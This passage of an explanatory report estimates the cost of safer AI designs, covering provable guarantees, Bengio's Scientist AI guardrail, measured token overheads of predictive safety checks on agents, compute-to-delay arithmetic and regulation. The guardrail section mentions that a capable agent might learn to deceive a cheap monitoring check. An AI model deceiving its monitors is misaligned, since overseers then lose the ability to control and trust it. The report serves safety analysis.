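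A guarantee can also make the system less useful. Where the world model is uncertain, Dalrymple and colleagues want it to err on the side of overestimating danger, so the system will sometimes refuse a safe action and produce less as a result. For systems that can't simply be switched off, such as self-driving cars, they also want a trustworthy backup that can take over, which someone has to design and verify.

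Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost per system to fall over time, because developers could reuse the same specification and verification methods, whereas they have to repeat thorough testing for each new AI system. As a hypothetical example, if the methods cost $5 billion to create and twenty systems used them, each system's share would be $250 million, plus the cost of its own proof. The paper argues that this "safety tax" would be spread across systems, but it doesn't estimate how large the tax would be.

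The argument works only if the first two parts stay valid. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that powerful AI will probably create situations with no precedent. Someone would then have to revise the world model, perhaps often, which would make the work a continuing expense, like computer security in Cotton-Barratt's comparison. A developer could make the proof easier by guaranteeing the system for only a short period, but would have to renew the guarantee each time it expired.

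More limited guarantees could arrive sooner and cost less. Dalrymple and colleagues mention software proven to have no bugs, reliable limits on where a machine can go, and remote off switches. Each solves a small part of the problem, and a developer can add it without redesigning the AI.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, thinks the danger comes from building AI systems that pursue goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without trying to influence them. People could use it for research, for designing safer AI, or as a guardrail that checks what other AI systems are about to do. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build it.

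Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more detailed design. Before training, software would rewrite the training text as statements that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The main part of the system, the Predictor, would learn from these to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Developers would never reward it for what happened after it answered, so training would give it no incentive to manipulate anyone. For hard questions, another part, the Explainer, would propose possible explanations, and the system would average the Predictor's estimates across them. A guardrail would withhold any answer that seemed likely to cause harm.

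Each stage adds a cost:

| Stage | Source of the extra cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Rewriting a huge body of text as labelled statements |
| Training | Getting close to the best possible probabilities may take very large amounts of compute |
| Answering | The system evaluates several explanations for one question |
| Checking | The guardrail needs further predictions, and it withholds some answers |

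The guardrail's formula compares the chance of harm if the system releases an answer with the chance if it doesn't, which takes two more predictions. If each used as much compute as the original answer, the total would triple, an overhead of 200%. Averaging over ten explanations could multiply compute by about ten. Both numbers are only illustrative, and a developer could skip these steps for easy or harmless questions. Nobody can measure the cost yet because the design isn't complete. For example, Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the data preparation but provide no finished method.

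The largest drawback of the Scientist AI design may be reduced capability. Developers now train their best models partly by reinforcement learning, but the design rules out any reward that would give the Predictor a preference about future events. Separate code that people can inspect would have to supply any planning and action a task needs. If this setup worked less well than a model trained to act, extra compute might not make up the difference.

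LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (Bengio et al., 2026) is more hopeful. It presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other. More computing power should bring the Predictor closer to the honest answer, so a developer would not have to trade accuracy against safety. But it might still not match an ordinary model built with the same amount of compute, and the paper acknowledges that the Predictor's competitiveness depends on separate assumptions.

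Their safety case has limits too. They prove that

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R,

where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any given level of accuracy before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues give reasons for expecting both numbers to be small, but have not measured either. The result also doesn't cover misuse or honest mistakes, and it doesn't establish the safety of agents that other people build around the Predictor. A company selling such an agent would have to pay for more safety work on top.

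Using Scientist AI as a guardrail adds a different cost. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes Bengio as saying the guardrail must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors. If a developer spent as much on training a separate guardrail as on training its agent, its training cost would double, reaching the 100% mark before it ran either of them. Sharing one guardrail among several companies would lower the cost for each. A cheap first check, like the one in Anthropic's classifiers, could also reduce the cost, but a clever agent might learn to deceive it.

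LawZero's funding gives little idea of the final price. LawZero started with $30 million, and in September 2026 it received C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The new money will pay for researchers and computing infrastructure. When LawZero began, Bengio said its aim was to demonstrate the method so that donors, governments or AI companies would pay to train the system at the scale of the leading models.

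### What a predictive guardrail cost in tests

Other researchers have tested a simpler guardrail that predicts the consequences of an action before an AI agent takes it. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four models office-style computer tasks and simulated household tasks. In the main tests, the same model chose the actions and predicted their consequences, so the guardrail was as capable as the agent, as Bengio recommends.

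They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without predictions. In the second, it could ask for a prediction but was free to ignore it. In the third, the guardrail checked every eligible action and sent dangerous ones back for revision. The table gives the average number of tokens per task. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

| | Computer tasks | Household tasks |
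|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 134,711 | 44,681 |
| Optional predictions | 288,096 (+114%) | 45,675 (+2%) |
| Compulsory checks | 850,448 (+531%) | 140,806 (+215%) |

Optional predictions added little on household tasks, mainly because the models rarely requested them. The percentages only approximate the compute overhead, since reading a token usually takes less compute than writing one.

The compulsory checks improved safety unevenly. On the computer tasks, all four models' scores for following the safety rules rose, by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but GLM-5.3-Flash's score for completing its work fell from 86 to 77. On the household tasks, the share finished with confirmed safety rose from 20% to 33% for Gemini-3.7-Flash but fell for the other three models.

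Zhao and colleagues found that the predictions were often unreliable, especially several steps ahead. When they deliberately altered some predictions, part of the safety gain remained. This suggests that some of the benefit came from making the agent reconsider, regardless of what was predicted. If so, a much cheaper prompt to reconsider might achieve much of the same improvement.

A developer could also check fewer actions. If the guardrail examined only one in ten and the cost fell in proportion, the overhead would be about 53% on computer tasks and 21% on household tasks. But as in Gooen's example, someone has to know which actions to check, and an action's harm may not be visible until several steps later.

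### When 10 or 100 times might be acceptable

Leike worried that a 10% alignment tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. But in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, he argues that a tax of 10 or even 100 times could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because these systems don't have to win customers and the companies that own them have good reason to share the findings. He is judging how large a tax would be acceptable, not predicting what aligned systems will cost.

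The result depends on how much research the systems have to do. In Leike's example, the research starts at 1% of a new model's development cost. A 10,000% tax would raise that to 101% of what the rest of the development costs, roughly doubling the total cost. To keep the research near 10% at that tax, it would have to start at only 0.1%.

Leike also considers the possibility that researchers need to solve alignment only once, with a method that works for every later system. Success would then depend on whether the world can raise enough money for that discovery. If the research would cost $1 billion without the tax and $200 billion were available, even a tax of 100 times that cost would be affordable, because the total would be $101 billion. The tax would change the outcome only if there were barely enough money without it.

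He says the first case holds only if the tax on each new generation of models is not much higher than on the last, because otherwise the taxes will compound. If alignment doubled the cost of every generation relative to the one before, the third would cost eight times as much as it would have without alignment.

Time matters as well as money. If the heavily taxed systems work slowly, alignment research may fall behind the capabilities of new models. Leike says that society would then have to slow or pause AI development, which he considers a very hard coordination problem. More computers would speed up work that many copies of a model can do at once, but not experiments that must run one after another.

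This suggests a possible use for models whose inner workings people can read. The lower end of their range, 100 times, is within the tax that Leike thinks might be tolerable. But a model also has to be capable enough to do useful research, and nobody has shown that a weight-sparse model could be.

### Turning extra compute into delay

AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A tax on compute can therefore be expressed as a wait. Suppose a safer system needs m times as much compute as an ordinary one, and the compute needed for any given ability shrinks by a factor of g each year. After t years, the safer system needs m / g^t times as much compute as the ordinary system needs today. It is level with today's ordinary system when g^t = m, so

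t = ln(m) / ln(g).

The rate of improvement is uncertain and differs between tasks. The table assumes two rates, a threefold and a sixfold gain each year. Here "10 times" means ten times the total compute, an overhead of 900%.

| Compute needed by the safer system | Delay at 3 times a year | Delay at 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (a 10% tax) | 1 month | under 1 month |
| 2 times (a 100% tax) | 7.6 months | 4.6 months |
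| 6.3 times (compulsory checks on computer tasks) | 20 months | 12 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months |
| 100 times | 50 months | 31 months |
| 1,000 times | 75 months | 46 months |

Large taxes look less hopeless when measured as delays. Each extra factor of ten in compute adds the same wait, so a system that needs 100 times the compute is delayed twice as long as one that needs ten times. Doubling the cost, the second threshold for a substantial tax, would mean a delay of less than eight months at either rate. Waits would be shorter if the developer also bought more computers each year.

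But a company that takes on the tax alone never catches up with its rivals. With a tenfold tax and a threefold gain each year, the safer system needs 25 months to match what an ordinary one can do today, and its untaxed rivals keep improving during that time. The company stays 25 months behind for as long as the tax remains tenfold. Only if every developer takes on the tax does it delay society as a whole instead of putting careful developers at a permanent disadvantage.

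By the same formula, a company three months ahead could bear a tax of about 32% on all its compute before its rivals caught up if efficiency triples each year, or about 57% if it rises sixfold. Either would cover the 20% that OpenAI estimates for monitoring, but not a guardrail that checks every action.

The calculation also assumes that the safer design benefits fully from general progress. A weight-sparse model might not, because chip makers design their products around dense models. If dense models became three times as efficient each year and sparse ones only twice, the gap would grow by half every year and be about five times as large after four years. The gap can also shrink, as it did with Anthropic's classifiers.

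### What rules could require

Existing AI laws are mostly about procedure. The European Union's AI Act and California's law on the most advanced models mainly require developers to assess risks, document their safeguards and report serious incidents. The AI Act also bans certain uses of AI. A developer might have to restrict a dangerous model to comply, but neither law requires it to choose a less capable design. Most of the cost of complying is therefore staff time and testing, which doesn't grow in proportion to a model's sales.

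Dalrymple and colleagues would go much further and require developers to prove that an AI system is safe once it passes a certain level of risk or capability, as the makers of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices must. A regulator could set a maximum frequency for accidents of a given size and leave the choice of design to the developer. They compare this with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade.

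A limit on risk should cost no more than a rule that requires one particular design, because developers can pick the cheapest method that works. But if nobody can yet prove that a very capable model meets the limit, the developer can't comply however much it spends, and loses all sales of the model until someone finds a way to prove it. A drug company is in the same position when a drug fails its trials. The regulator could set a weaker limit first and a stricter one later, as EPA did with car emissions.

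A rule that required readable reasoning might cost little at first and more later. Today it would mostly change who can see the reasoning. The larger cost would come if developers found that silent reasoning worked much better and the law stopped them from using it. A forecast made when the rule passed could then be far too low, whereas forecasts for car emission controls were more often too high.

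A rule requiring AI agents to predict the results of every action before taking it would be among the most expensive. Based on figures from Zhao and colleagues, it would add 215% to 531% to an agent's running cost without reliably making household tasks safer. A regulator would have a much better case for requiring these predictions only before actions that could do serious harm, such as changing the controls of a power grid.

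A rule could set a minimum share of research spending for safety instead of regulating the design. If a company had to spend a third of its AI research budget on safety and spent the rest on capabilities, the development overhead would be 50% of capabilities spending. If research made up 40% of the company's total costs, safety research would be about 13% of the total, an overhead of about 15% on all other costs. The cost attributable to the rule would be lower, because companies already do some safety research and would have an incentive to relabel other work as safety. Companies could also ignore the findings and keep selling the cheaper, less safe design.
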